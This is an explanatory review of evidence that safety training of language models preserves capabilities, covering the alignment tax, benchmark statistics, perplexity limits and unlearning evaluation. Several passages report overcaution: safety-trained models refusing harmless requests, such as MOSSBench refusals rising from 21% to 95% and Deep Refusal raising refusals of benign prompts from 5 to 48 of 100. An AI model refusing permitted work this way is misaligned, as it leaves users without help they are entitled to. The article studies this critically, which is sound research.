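# Weak Evidence That Safety Training Left Capabilities Intact

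## What a claim of "no capability loss" asserts

Safety training is any change to a trained language model's weights meant to make the model safer, for instance by teaching it to refuse requests for help with a crime. Researchers who propose a new kind of safety training usually report that attacks on the model succeed less often and that its other abilities did not suffer. The second result is a preservation claim. It is hard to establish because nobody can test everything a language model does. Researchers instead rely on proxies, which are easy to run and stand in for capability as a whole, such as a score for how fluent the text is, average marks on a few benchmarks, or the share of prompts on which another language model prefers the model's answers after safety training to its answers before.

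*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) makes a typical preservation claim, that its method "substantially improves safety with only a marginal impact on general capabilities". The claim rests on five tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions, with an AI judge comparing the answers to those of an older model), GSM8K and MATH500 (school and competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). For one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average score fell from 71.68 before the training to 71.39 after it. The claim therefore combines a comparison with the baseline model (the same model just before the safety training), a choice of five proxies, an average over them, and a judgment that a drop of 0.29 points is too small to worry about.

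### The main kinds of safety training

The simplest kind is supervised refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe such pairs as the staple of most safety methods.

Preference training teaches a model from comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the standard version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's own answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.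 A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains the model until it can no longer answer questions about, say, dangerous pathogens. That loss is intended, so the claim of "no capability loss" covers only the model's other capabilities.

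Activation steering changes a model's behavior without changing its weights, so it is not training. While a model runs, each layer passes a vector of numbers to the next, and a researcher can add another vector to it. Li and colleagues compare these vectors on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a "refusal direction" **d**, then replace the vector **h** at one layer with **h** + **d**. The steered model refuses even harmless requests, so they use it only as a teacher. An unsteered copy of the model learns to match the teacher's probabilities on harmful requests, but only for 50 tokens (word fragments) typical of refusals. This step changes the copy's weights, so *SafeSteer* as a whole counts as safety training.

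### Capability, willingness and format

A model's capability on a task is the best it can do when prompted properly. A test records only what the model did during that test, which also depends on whether it refused to answer and whether its answer was in the expected format.

The literature often conflates refusing to answer with losing the ability to answer. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) gives "over-refusal or excessive caution on benign inputs" as its examples of the drawbacks of alignment. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, inconveniences the person asking. But a model that refuses a chemistry homework question may still be able to answer it if prompted differently, whereas no prompt can recover knowledge the model has lost. A benchmark that marks refusals as wrong gives a model that refuses the same score of zero as a model that has lost the knowledge.

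The format of a test can affect scores more than the change being tested. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether a prompt designed to make models helpful and harmless had hurt their performance on Lambada, a word-prediction test. The layout of the test questions changed the scores far more than the prompt did. Preference training also complicates measurement because it narrows the range of text a model is likely to produce. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried to measure gender bias by asking models to complete phrases like "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than plain ones to continue with a gendered word at all, so the measurement was mostly noise, which is a risk for any test that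 scores fixed continuations.

### Three things the claim could mean

"No capability loss" can mean at least three things: that the researchers detected no loss, that any loss is smaller than some stated amount, or that no ability was harmed. Most papers have evidence for the first, weakest claim but use wording that suggests the last.

Failing to detect a loss does not show that the loss is small. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, Li and colleagues' safety-trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 90.85% against 92.07% for the baseline, or 149 problems solved instead of 151. A difference of two problems should not count as a detected loss, but treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the change that runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 5. Comparing the two models problem by problem would probably narrow that range, but HumanEval on its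 own is still too small to show that the loss is at most one point.

To claim that a loss is small, a researcher also has to say what small means, ideally by declaring a margin before running the test, as in equivalence testing. There is no agreed margin. Li and colleagues call a loss of 0.29 points marginal, while *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes as "modest" results that include a drop of about 4.5 points on MMLU, some fifteen times as much. Many authors do not quantify the noise in their results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

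Suppose a researcher does establish that the loss on a test is tiny. Other abilities can still have collapsed. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a comparison method, DPO-Mix, which applies preference training to an even mixture of helpfulness and safety examples. Its MMLU score stayed at exactly 70.61. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, enough to limit any loss on that test to roughly one point. Meanwhile the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 96.02% to 68.76%. Had Li and colleagues left AlpacaEval out, the other four scores would have averaged 66.7 after training against 65.6 before, and DPO-Mix would have looked like a slight improvement. (Whether those 27 points are lost *capability* is another matter. An AI judge compared the answers, so curt or overcautious replies could explain some of the fall, or all of it.)

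Some papers draw conclusions about general capability from a few tests. *ACTR* (2026) concludes that its method "does not degrade general capabilities" from two benchmarks, one of academic knowledge and one of school mathematics, each in five languages. Average scores rose on both, which is good evidence about those two abilities but no evidence about programming. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which concerns steering instead of training, reports that most of the measured loss was on GSM8K for one of three models. It cites the limited damage, confined to a small subset of tasks, as a sign that general capability survived. That is a fair point about the average, but someone who wanted the model for arithmetic would draw a different conclusion.

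### How safety training could cost capability

The most direct way safety training can reduce capabilities is by making the model forget. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, and training on refusals does nothing to preserve its French, for example. Developers therefore add countermeasures. Li and colleagues confine the training signal to their 50 tokens. *Beyond Safe Answers* describes a penalty that grows as the new model's token-by-token predictions on harmless text diverge from those of a reference model. This penalty should work well for the kinds of harmless text in the training set, but it protects skills that the set never exercises only by luck.

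Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a measurement by Rong and colleagues on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that pair images with text. One model refused 21.0% of them before safety fine-tuning, 95.0% after fine-tuning on the VLGuard dataset, and 64.0% after a different safety method. Text models show a milder form of the problem. *PolicyAlign* (2026) finds that existing training methods largely reduce compliance on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. These are primarily losses of willingness rather than capability, though the difference may not matter to a user who gets no answer.

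A third possibility is that safety training teaches reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to reason less. Wang and colleagues report that forcing such a model to skip or shorten its reasoning made its answers less harmful on two safety tests. Training that rewards only harmless answers could therefore encourage the model to reason less, which would probably make it worse at hard mathematics.

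Shifts in style and format can also sharply lower a score while leaving the skill mostly intact. Li and colleagues' tables may contain an example. After training with W-DOOR, another of their comparison methods, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 66.34% to 1.44% on GSM8K, but it still solved 13.20% of the much harder MATH500 problems, down from 30.00%. A model that had simply lost its arithmetic skill should not do better on competition problems than on grade-school ones. An answer format that the scoring program failed to read would produce this pattern, though it is unlikely to explain the whole decline, since the model's HumanEval score also halved.

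### History: the alignment tax, 2021–2022

The older name for capability lost through safety training is "alignment tax". Newer papers often say "safety tax", which Wang and colleagues define as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". That definition assumes there is a loss, which has to be measured. It is better to define the safety tax as whatever capability is lost through safety training, which might be none.

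Askell and colleagues used the older term in 2021 for an intervention much lighter than today's safety training. They gave each model a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and in some experiments trained the prompt's effect into the weights. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, they found a small tax that hardly varied with model size. They warned that these results did not mean heavier interventions would leave capabilities intact.

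Within months, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a heavier intervention, applying preference training to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, and scores fell on several public benchmarks. They then tried mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to help the model retain what it had learned before. The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, with no worked examples in the prompt.

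| Test | GPT-3 | Preference training | Preference training plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension, F1) | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (reasoning over paragraphs, F1) | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag (common sense, % correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The recovery in the last column suggests that forgetting caused much of the drop. A simpler fix, penalizing the model more heavily for moving away from its starting point, did not restore the scores on a small version of the model, even at 100 times the default penalty.

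Adding a few worked examples to the prompt shrinks the gap between GPT-3 and the final model on DROP from 12 points to 2, so most of the apparent loss in reading ability was due to prompting. DROP looks like an exception only without those examples, where the pretraining text barely helped. The model trained without the pretraining text still loses more than 7 points with the examples, which looks more like a real loss of ability.

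Ouyang and colleagues' human raters preferred the final InstructGPT to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. Adding the pretraining text made little difference to their preferences, although it reduced the loss in reading comprehension from 20 points to 4.

InstructGPT was trained mainly to follow instructions, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that its training did not cover harmlessness. They trained their own RLHF models for both. They asked whether such training compromises capabilities and answered, for large models, with "an almost-categorical no". Averaged over seven benchmarks, small models scored much worse after the training, which they called severe alignment taxes. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better after the training when the prompt had no examples, and about the same when it did. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

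This is the best-known early evidence that safety training need not reduce capabilities, but it has caveats, several of which Bai and colleagues raise themselves. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have suited the large models better than the small ones. The multiple-choice layout also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. On programming, prompting the code model well, without RLHF, worked slightly better than RLHF, so the training had probably made an existing skill easier to elicit. The comparison was also with raw pretrained models, and the RLHF models were trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a gain from helpfulness training could have hidden a loss from harmlessness training.

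Small models still sometimes lose capability. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports a 9% drop on MMLU for a safety-trained model with 4 billion parameters. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that a popular safety-preserving fine-tuning method consistently lowered capability in Llama models, with mixed results for Qwen.

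### Why it matters whether safety is free

Ouyang and colleagues warned that a technique with a high alignment tax might never be adopted, because a tax gives people a reason to use unaligned models that do the job better. Bai and colleagues concluded from their own results that there was little reason to deploy models without alignment training. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on an AI safety forum, quotes a wiki entry saying that with no tax, developers might as well align every system, while with a maximal tax, alignment destroys all performance and is practically impossible.

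The essay goes further and argues that some alignment methods make models more capable, with RLHF as the main example. According to the essay, all the major laboratories adopted RLHF because it made their products better, whatever they thought about safety. One commenter objected that this credits safety with a gain that comes from helpfulness. The commenter argued that if raters rewarded helpful answers and ignored harmlessness, the resulting model would probably be at least as capable. If that is right, RLHF as a whole can improve capabilities even while its safety component reduces them, and a comparison with the raw model will never show that reduction.

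## The evidence that safety papers offer

Four papers from 2026 illustrate the evidence offered for claims that safety training preserved capabilities. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took models that can read images and fine-tuned them on 700 menacing pictures with neutral questions such as "What does this image show?", expecting exposure to threats to make the models more cautious. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained models to refuse while switching off, a few at a time, the neurons that refusals most depend on, so the models had to learn other ways to refuse. *ACTR* rewards a model when its answer agrees with its own written reasoning about whether a request is safe. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model that bad behavior belongs only in a special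 context with an invented name, and did so before the fine-tuning that turns the model into an assistant.

| Paper | Capability tests | Questions | Error bars | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | MMLU, MMMU | 14,042 and 900 | None | "preserving general capabilities" |
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko | MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA | 817 to 14,042 | None | "largely preserving general capabilities" |
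| *ACTR* | MMMLU and MGSM in five languages | About 14,000 and 250 per language | None | "preserves general utility" |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Eight, from everyday physics to competition mathematics | 30 to about 14,000 | Yes, over five fine-tuned copies | Catastrophic loss is "not an obvious confounder" |

None of the papers gives question counts for these tests, so the table uses the usual test set sizes. The paper with the most tests draws the weakest conclusion.

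### Losses that are "normal" for safety training

Yang and colleagues ran their before-and-after tests on only one of the six models they trained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. MMLU fell from 68.52% to 68.13%, and MMMU, which asks college-level questions about images, fell from 50.56% to 50.11%. Both changes could easily be noise. The MMMU scores match 455 and 451 correct answers on the 900 questions in its public validation set, a difference of four questions. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the change that runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4. On the full MMLU, the interval runs from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 0.7.

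Yang and colleagues defend the drops as "within the normal variance of safety fine-tuning methods" instead of giving intervals. This is circular, because the question is how much capability safety fine-tuning normally removes. If every safety method lowered MMLU scores by half a point, each new paper could compare its drop with everyone else's, find it normal and report that capabilities had survived. The losses could also add up. A developer who applied five such methods in a row might lose two points even though each drop looked normal. Comparing safety methods with each other helps someone who has already decided to use one find the least damaging, but it doesn't measure how much capability that method removes.

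The comparison doesn't even favor the new method. Yang and colleagues cite work by Zong and colleagues, whose VLGuard dataset changed MMLU scores by between −0.08 and +1.79 points, and place their own drops "at the lower end of this range". A change of −0.39 is below the range. (It would fit if the plus signs in the cited figures meant losses, but Yang and colleagues write their own losses with a minus.)

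A more useful yardstick would be how much the MMLU score changes from simply training the model again. The best comparison is a matched control, a copy of the model given the same amount of training without the safety content, which here would mean training on 700 harmless pictures. Even without one, Yang and colleagues could have roughly estimated how much the score varies between training runs by running MMLU on the twelve additional copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B they trained. They trained each copy on 50 threatening images to compare visual styles, but tested the copies only for resistance to attack.

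They also count MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, as evidence that their method preserves capabilities. But they report scores only for their own method and two rival defenses, not for the original model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their method scored 48.5 and VLGuard 48.6. Without the original model's score, we can't tell whether the two methods left performance unchanged or both lowered it, which they could have done by as much as ten points.

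### Counting truthfulness as a capability

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models before and after training on five multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (common sense), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (questions that can lead the model to repeat a popular misconception). They describe most of the changes as slight. The table shows the changes on two of the tests, in percentage points, followed by two averages that their paper does not report.

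| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Mean of all five tests | Mean without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +9.14 | −1.77 | +0.72 | −1.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | +14.26 | −0.37 | +3.11 | +0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +13.78 | −3.15 | +2.05 | −0.89 |
| Qwen-3-4B | +11.75 | +0.69 | +2.08 | −0.34 |

On Llama-3.2-3B, the jump in TruthfulQA raises the mean by about 2 points even though MMLU fell by more than 3. Without TruthfulQA, the mean falls instead of rising for three of the four models. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko deserve credit for reporting every change separately, since a single average would have hidden these losses.

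Dashtbani and Dmitrienko do not say how many MMLU questions they ran, which partly determines whether a loss of 3.15 points is slight. Their changes on ARC and WinoGrande correspond to whole numbers of questions on the full test sets (a gain of 1.03 points on WinoGrande is 13 questions out of 1,267), so they probably ran MMLU in full as well. In that case, Llama-3.2-3B got about 440 fewer questions right after training, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a loss of about 4.3. The loss is then real, and about eight times as large as the one that Yang and colleagues called normal. The biggest drop that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report, 3.67 points for Llama-3-8B on ARC, is less certain because ARC has only 1,172 questions. Its interval runs from a loss of nearly 8 points to a very small gain.

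The gains of 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA probably can't offset a loss of knowledge, any more than a drop in successful attacks could. TruthfulQA is arguably a capability test, since rejecting a misconception takes knowledge and users want true answers. But honesty is also one of the aims of alignment training, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko point out, and about 2,000 training examples are very unlikely to have taught four different models enough facts to produce those gains. More likely, the training taught the models to avoid tempting false answers. That is welcome, but it is what the training was meant to do. The paper's abstract sensibly lists truthfulness separately from general capabilities.

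Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also claim a negligible effect on "instruction-following ability", which none of the five tests measures. Their results for an earlier defense, Deep Refusal, show that such tests can miss a large increase in refusals. Llama-3-8B refused 5 of 100 harmless but alarming-sounding requests before any extra training and 48 of 100 after training with Deep Refusal. Yet its HellaSwag score rose from 64.92% to 72.59%, and its WinoGrande score also rose, so those scores alone would suggest that Deep Refusal had improved the model. Researchers normally score these two tests by checking which of the listed answers the model assigns the highest probability, which gives it no chance to refuse.

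### Gains that are too large

Some of the score increases in *ACTR* are suspicious. Gemma4-12B rose from 50.98% to 64.41% on the English part of MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, after training on 4,200 translated attempts to extract harmful answers. That training would not teach a model law or chemistry. The Thai scores, 4.86% before training and 8.37% after, are even stranger, because guessing on these four-option questions would get 25%. A model that scores so far below chance must be failing, on most questions, to produce an answer that the scoring program accepts.

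If so, the MMMLU scores for Gemma4-12B are a poor measure of its knowledge before or after training, and much of the increase is probably a change in how it wrote its answers. Such effects can be large. In a small experiment on GSM8K, Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer, and the score for the same output went from 23.2% to 56.6%. A gain of that kind could easily hide a real loss of several points.

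The scores for the other model, Qwen3-8B, look more believable. Its MMMLU average rose slightly, from 55.11% to 55.45%. Chinese, Korean and Thai, which were in the training data, improved, but English and Japanese, which were not, fell by 1.08 and 1.21 points. With about 14,000 questions per language, losses of that size are at the edge of what chance could produce, so a question-by-question comparison would be worth doing. The same split does not appear in school mathematics. On MGSM, Japanese improved by 4.8 points along with the three trained languages, and English lost one question out of 250. Better mathematics outside English is at least plausible, because the method aims to make models use their (mostly English) reasoning when they answer in other languages.

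The choice of tests leaves two further problems. *ACTR* trains on six languages but reports no capability scores for Afrikaans, Nepali or Bengali, although both benchmarks exist in Bengali. The researchers also used MGSM when designing the method, limiting how many neurons they selected because masking more of them hurt MGSM scores. That is a reasonable way to protect a model's mathematics, but it makes MGSM a more favorable test of the finished method than a benchmark that played no part in the design.

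### A weaker claim with better support

O'Brien and colleagues tested capabilities for a different reason. After teaching a model about the special context, they fine-tuned it on dangerous advice and measured how often it misbehaved outside that context. A model that training has badly damaged may give less harmful advice only because it can no longer give coherent advice, so they had to check that this was not why their models misbehaved less.

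They evaluated every model on eight benchmarks, including difficult science questions, competition mathematics, precise instruction-following and factual recall. For each version of the method, they fine-tuned five copies of the model on the same dangerous advice, each in a different style: plain English, German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse. Error bars showed the spread between the copies. On most benchmarks, scores varied little across all the methods and baselines. They concluded only that catastrophic capability losses were not an obvious explanation for their safety results.

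The evidence is good enough for that conclusion, because a badly damaged model would almost certainly do poorly on at least one of eight such varied tests, even if each measurement were quite noisy. Showing that the loss was under one point would take much stronger evidence. The error bars reflect differences between the five copies but leave out the uncertainty from having few questions. That uncertainty is severe for AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. None of the eight benchmarks tests programming, although a quarter of the conversations used to train the model as an assistant were about software engineering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their method interferes with learning new skills.

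Their experiment includes something close to a matched control. To test whether the subject of the early training mattered, they gave some models the same amount of early training on harmless content. In one version, the documents described an AI that related every question to baking whenever it was in the special context. If a model trained on documents about unsafe AIs did worse on the benchmarks than the model trained on the baking documents, the extra training alone could not explain the gap. The other three papers report no capability comparison of this kind.

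### An audit of claims about compressed models

These four papers are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common such gaps are. Singh conducted a more systematic audit in a related field, model compression, where engineers store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. These engineers often make a preservation claim too, saying that the compressed model works about as well as the original.

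Singh fixed the sampling rules in advance and collected 17 claims from papers that propose compression methods, official descriptions of compressed models, and documentation from companies that make software for running models. One claim turned out not to meet the inclusion rule. None of the other 16 came with a margin declared beforehand or with the model's question-by-question outputs on the tests that the claim relied on, though three sources had released outputs for other tests. For five of the 16, the source reported too little for a reader to assess the claim numerically.

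Singh found that two models with nearly the same score often disagree on many individual questions. Without the models' outputs, an outsider can't check for such disagreements. Singh audited whether the published evidence is enough to support the claims, and does not call any of them false.

Singh also limits the results to the 16 sources. Even if those sources were a random sample of the field, finding no declared margins among them would be compatible with as many as 17% of all such claims having one.

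The results apply to safety papers only by analogy, and the analogy has weaknesses. Equivalence is the main selling point of a compressed model, so one might expect its makers to document it more carefully than safety researchers, who treat it as a side condition. (Yang and colleagues put their MMLU and MMMU scores in an appendix.) That suggests safety papers would do no better. But Singh's sources include product documentation, which probably meets a lower standard than research papers. The claims also differ because compression should ideally leave every answer unchanged, while safety training should change some, so safety researchers have to decide which changes count as losses before a margin is meaningful.

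None of the four safety papers declares a margin either. Yang and colleagues come closest by noting that both of their drops are under 0.5%, but they don't explain why they chose that figure or say that they chose it in advance. Finding out how typical this is would require an audit like Singh's that selected safety papers by a rule fixed beforehand.

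## Fluency and perplexity scores

Researchers who work on unlearning and activation steering often also measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text (perplexity) or how natural its sentences sound (fluency), which takes less work than running a benchmark. These scores readily reveal when a model has broken down, but they are much weaker evidence that a model that seems intact has kept all its earlier capabilities.

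### How the scores work

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To compute perplexity, a researcher takes a text that the model did not write, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms. That average is the mean loss, and perplexity is its exponential. For a text of T tokens:

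perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to token xₜ given the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicted the text better would have a lower one. Many papers report log perplexity, which is the mean loss. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that the loss in base 2 is the number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

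Researchers can also have a second model compute the perplexity of text that the first one wrote. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model that keeps repeating one sentence can get an excellent score. Researchers can detect this by measuring repetition. The simplest measure is the share of word pairs or triples (n-grams) in an answer that have already appeared in it. Another is n-gram entropy, −Σ f log₂ f, where f is each distinct n-gram's share of the total. Twelve words that repeat "the cat" contain eleven word pairs but only two different ones, for an entropy of about 1 bit. Eleven different pairs would give about 3.5 bits. Twelve words drawn at random from a dictionary would also give about 3.5, so high entropy doesn't show that the text makes sense.

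An AI judge can catch both. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, the judge rates a text 0 if it is unnatural, 1 if it has noticeable errors and 2 if it is fluent. The judge is told to ignore completeness, relevance and informativeness, so "Canberra is the capital of Austria" should get a 2. This makes sense within AxBench, which separately rates whether the steering worked and whether the answer followed the instruction, and combines the three ratings so that a zero on any of them gives zero overall. The fluency rating is misleading only when someone uses it without the other two as evidence that capabilities survived.

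### Detecting collapse

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, tried to delete thousands of facts from two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J-6B, and checked fluency by measuring log perplexity on 1,000 samples of educational web text. One method they compared, SeUL, reverses the usual training objective on chosen stretches of text, so the model learns to make the right words less likely. Their own method, LaW, makes a constrained change to the weights in certain layers. The table shows GPT2-XL's results as the number of facts to be deleted grew. Accuracy is the average over Lambada, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy (easier school science).

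| Known facts to remove | SeUL: log perplexity | SeUL: accuracy | LaW: log perplexity | LaW: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.66 | 51.1% | 2.66 | 51.1% |
| 1,212 | 2.69 | 49.1% | 2.68 | 51.1% |
| 3,680 | 10.82 | 35.6% | 2.73 | 48.9% |
| 26,896 | 96.95 | 16.5% | 2.75 | 48.3% |

GPT-2 models have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a log perplexity of 10.82. By the third row, SeUL had left GPT2-XL predicting web text no better than guessing. A log perplexity of 97 is far worse than guessing. It means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of around 10⁻⁴², and its accuracy on those three tests was about what guessing would produce. Perplexity is useful for exposing damage this severe, particularly in unlearning, where a broken model also "forgets" everything it was supposed to forget.

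The model in the third row still scored well above guessing on the accuracy tests, despite its extremely high perplexity. Even a perplexity that high is an unreliable guide to how much ability is left.

### Why a narrow loss hardly shows

Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text are answers, such as a name, a date or the result of a sum, and the rest are surrounding prose. Suppose also that safety training lowers the probability the model gives to the right answer token from 90% to 12%, so that it goes from answering almost every such question correctly to getting most of them wrong. The loss on each answer token rises by ln(0.90/0.12), or about 2.01, but the average loss over the whole text rises by only 0.02, which increases perplexity by 2%.

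A researcher with enough text could detect a 2% rise in perplexity, but it would be hard to interpret because a harmless change can produce the same rise. If the probability of every correct token fell from 50% to 49%, perplexity would also rise by 2%, and the model's answers would barely change. Questions about any one specialty probably make up much less than 1% of the tokens in ordinary web text. If they made up 0.1%, the same collapse in accuracy would raise perplexity by only 0.2%.

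The experiment by Wang and colleagues closely matches this arithmetic. After LaW removed the smallest set of facts, GPT2-XL could produce only about 6 of the 1,212 facts it had known, and its log perplexity rose from 2.66 to 2.68, which is again a 2% rise in perplexity. GPT-J-6B lost all 1,951 of the facts it had known in the same dataset, and its log perplexity rose from 2.31 to 2.32. These facts were deleted on purpose, but if safety training had deleted them by accident, the loss would have been almost impossible to detect from the perplexity score.

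Perplexity also understates damage to long chains of reasoning. The calculation supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, so the model's mistakes don't affect its later predictions. Suppose a mathematical solution has 100 tokens that all have to be right, and the probability of getting each one right falls from 99.9% to 99%. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct solution drops from 90% to 37%. Perplexity rises by less than 1%, even on a text made up entirely of such solutions.

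### Unlearning with the perplexity intact

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, give the clearest example of accuracy falling while perplexity holds steady. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then tested the model on three neighboring MMLU subjects it was supposed to keep: virology, college biology and computer security. They also divided the model's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before, on WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, and on text from the neighboring subjects.

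| Method | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on neighboring text | Accuracy on neighboring subjects (relative change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | × 1.7 | × 1.1 | 0% |
| RMU | × 1.0 | × 10² | −28% |
| Adaptive-RMU | × 1.0 | × 10⁵ | −49% |
| SimNPO | × 1.1 | × 10²⁹ | −23% |
| NPO | × 1.1 | × 10³⁰ | −16% |
| DPO | × 1.0 | × 10²⁸ | −7% |

RMU and its variant Adaptive-RMU disrupt the model's internal activations when it reads hazardous text. Both left WikiText perplexity unchanged to one decimal place but lowered accuracy on the neighboring subjects. The reported losses are relative, so the absolute accuracies have to be estimated. Four other methods destroyed the model, and its accuracy on those subjects fell by 57% to 59%. If the destroyed models were guessing among four options, the original accuracy was about 61%. RMU would then have cut it to about 44% and Adaptive-RMU to about 31%,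 not far above the 25% expected by chance. Researchers who reported only WikiText perplexity could have called either result a success.

Obliviate shows the opposite error. It raised WikiText perplexity by 70% and cost the model no measurable accuracy on the neighboring subjects.

One remedy is to measure perplexity on text close to what the training targeted. This would have revealed a problem with both RMU methods, but it is a poor guide to the size of the problem. Among the five methods that substantially damaged performance on the neighboring text, the two with the smallest increases in perplexity had the largest losses of accuracy. DPO multiplied perplexity on that text by 10²⁸, yet the model lost only 7% of its accuracy there. This is probably because a multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank the right option above three others, which it can do even if it assigns the whole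 text a very low probability.

### What TRIAGE measures instead

Ataee and Triantafillou keep perplexity as a secondary check on fluency and classify methods by what happened inside the model. For each weight θᵢ, they work out how steeply the loss on a passage would change if that weight moved slightly, square the result and average it over many passages. This gives the weight's Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to it. With **F** as the list of these values for all the weights they examine, they report the shift

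‖**F**(before) − **F**(after)‖ / ‖**F**(before)‖ × 100%

on three sets of text: hazardous material, neighboring material that the model should keep, and WikiText. A second measure, of how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, supplements the first but plays no part in the classification.

TRIAGE classifies a method by how much it shifts the scores on hazardous text, neighboring text and WikiText. If all three shifts are below 1.5%, TRIAGE counts the method as having done nothing. If the WikiText shift is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two, it counts the method as having damaged the model globally. Otherwise, the classification depends on whether the neighboring text shifted less than the hazardous text. DPO shifted the hazardous text by 7.6%, the neighboring text by 17.8% and WikiText by 0.2%, so comparing hazardous text with WikiText alone would have made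 it look precisely targeted.

These shifts don't measure capability either. Of the 12 methods, DPO had the largest shift on neighboring text, but its accuracy there barely fell. Across all 12, the gap between the hazardous and neighboring shifts was essentially uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in accuracy (r = −0.13). The categories can also be uncertain. TRIAGE puts RMU in the better class and Adaptive-RMU in the worse one, but for each method the confidence intervals for the two shifts overlap. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend the tool for choosing which models need further testing, which seems the right use for it. For checking a preservation claim, the more valuable part is probably the neighboring set of text, which also works with an ordinary accuracy test.

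Their retraining experiment suggests that "loss" may be too strong a word. A modest amount of further training restored 27 points of accuracy on the hazardous questions for RMU and 30 for Adaptive-RMU, which means much of that knowledge was suppressed or easy to relearn. The missing virology might come back just as easily, though a user of the model as released would still get wrong answers.

### Steering

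The evidence from activation steering is less direct. A researcher who adds a vector to a model's activations also chooses a strength, the number by which to multiply the vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that high strengths can degrade the quality of the text. A researcher can use a fluency score to rule out strengths that are too high. But a good score at the chosen strength is then no longer independent evidence, because the researcher would have rejected a strength with a bad score.

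Some researchers don't even use that filter. In the multiple-choice experiments in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 at each of 22 layers and kept the strength that best produced the target behavior.

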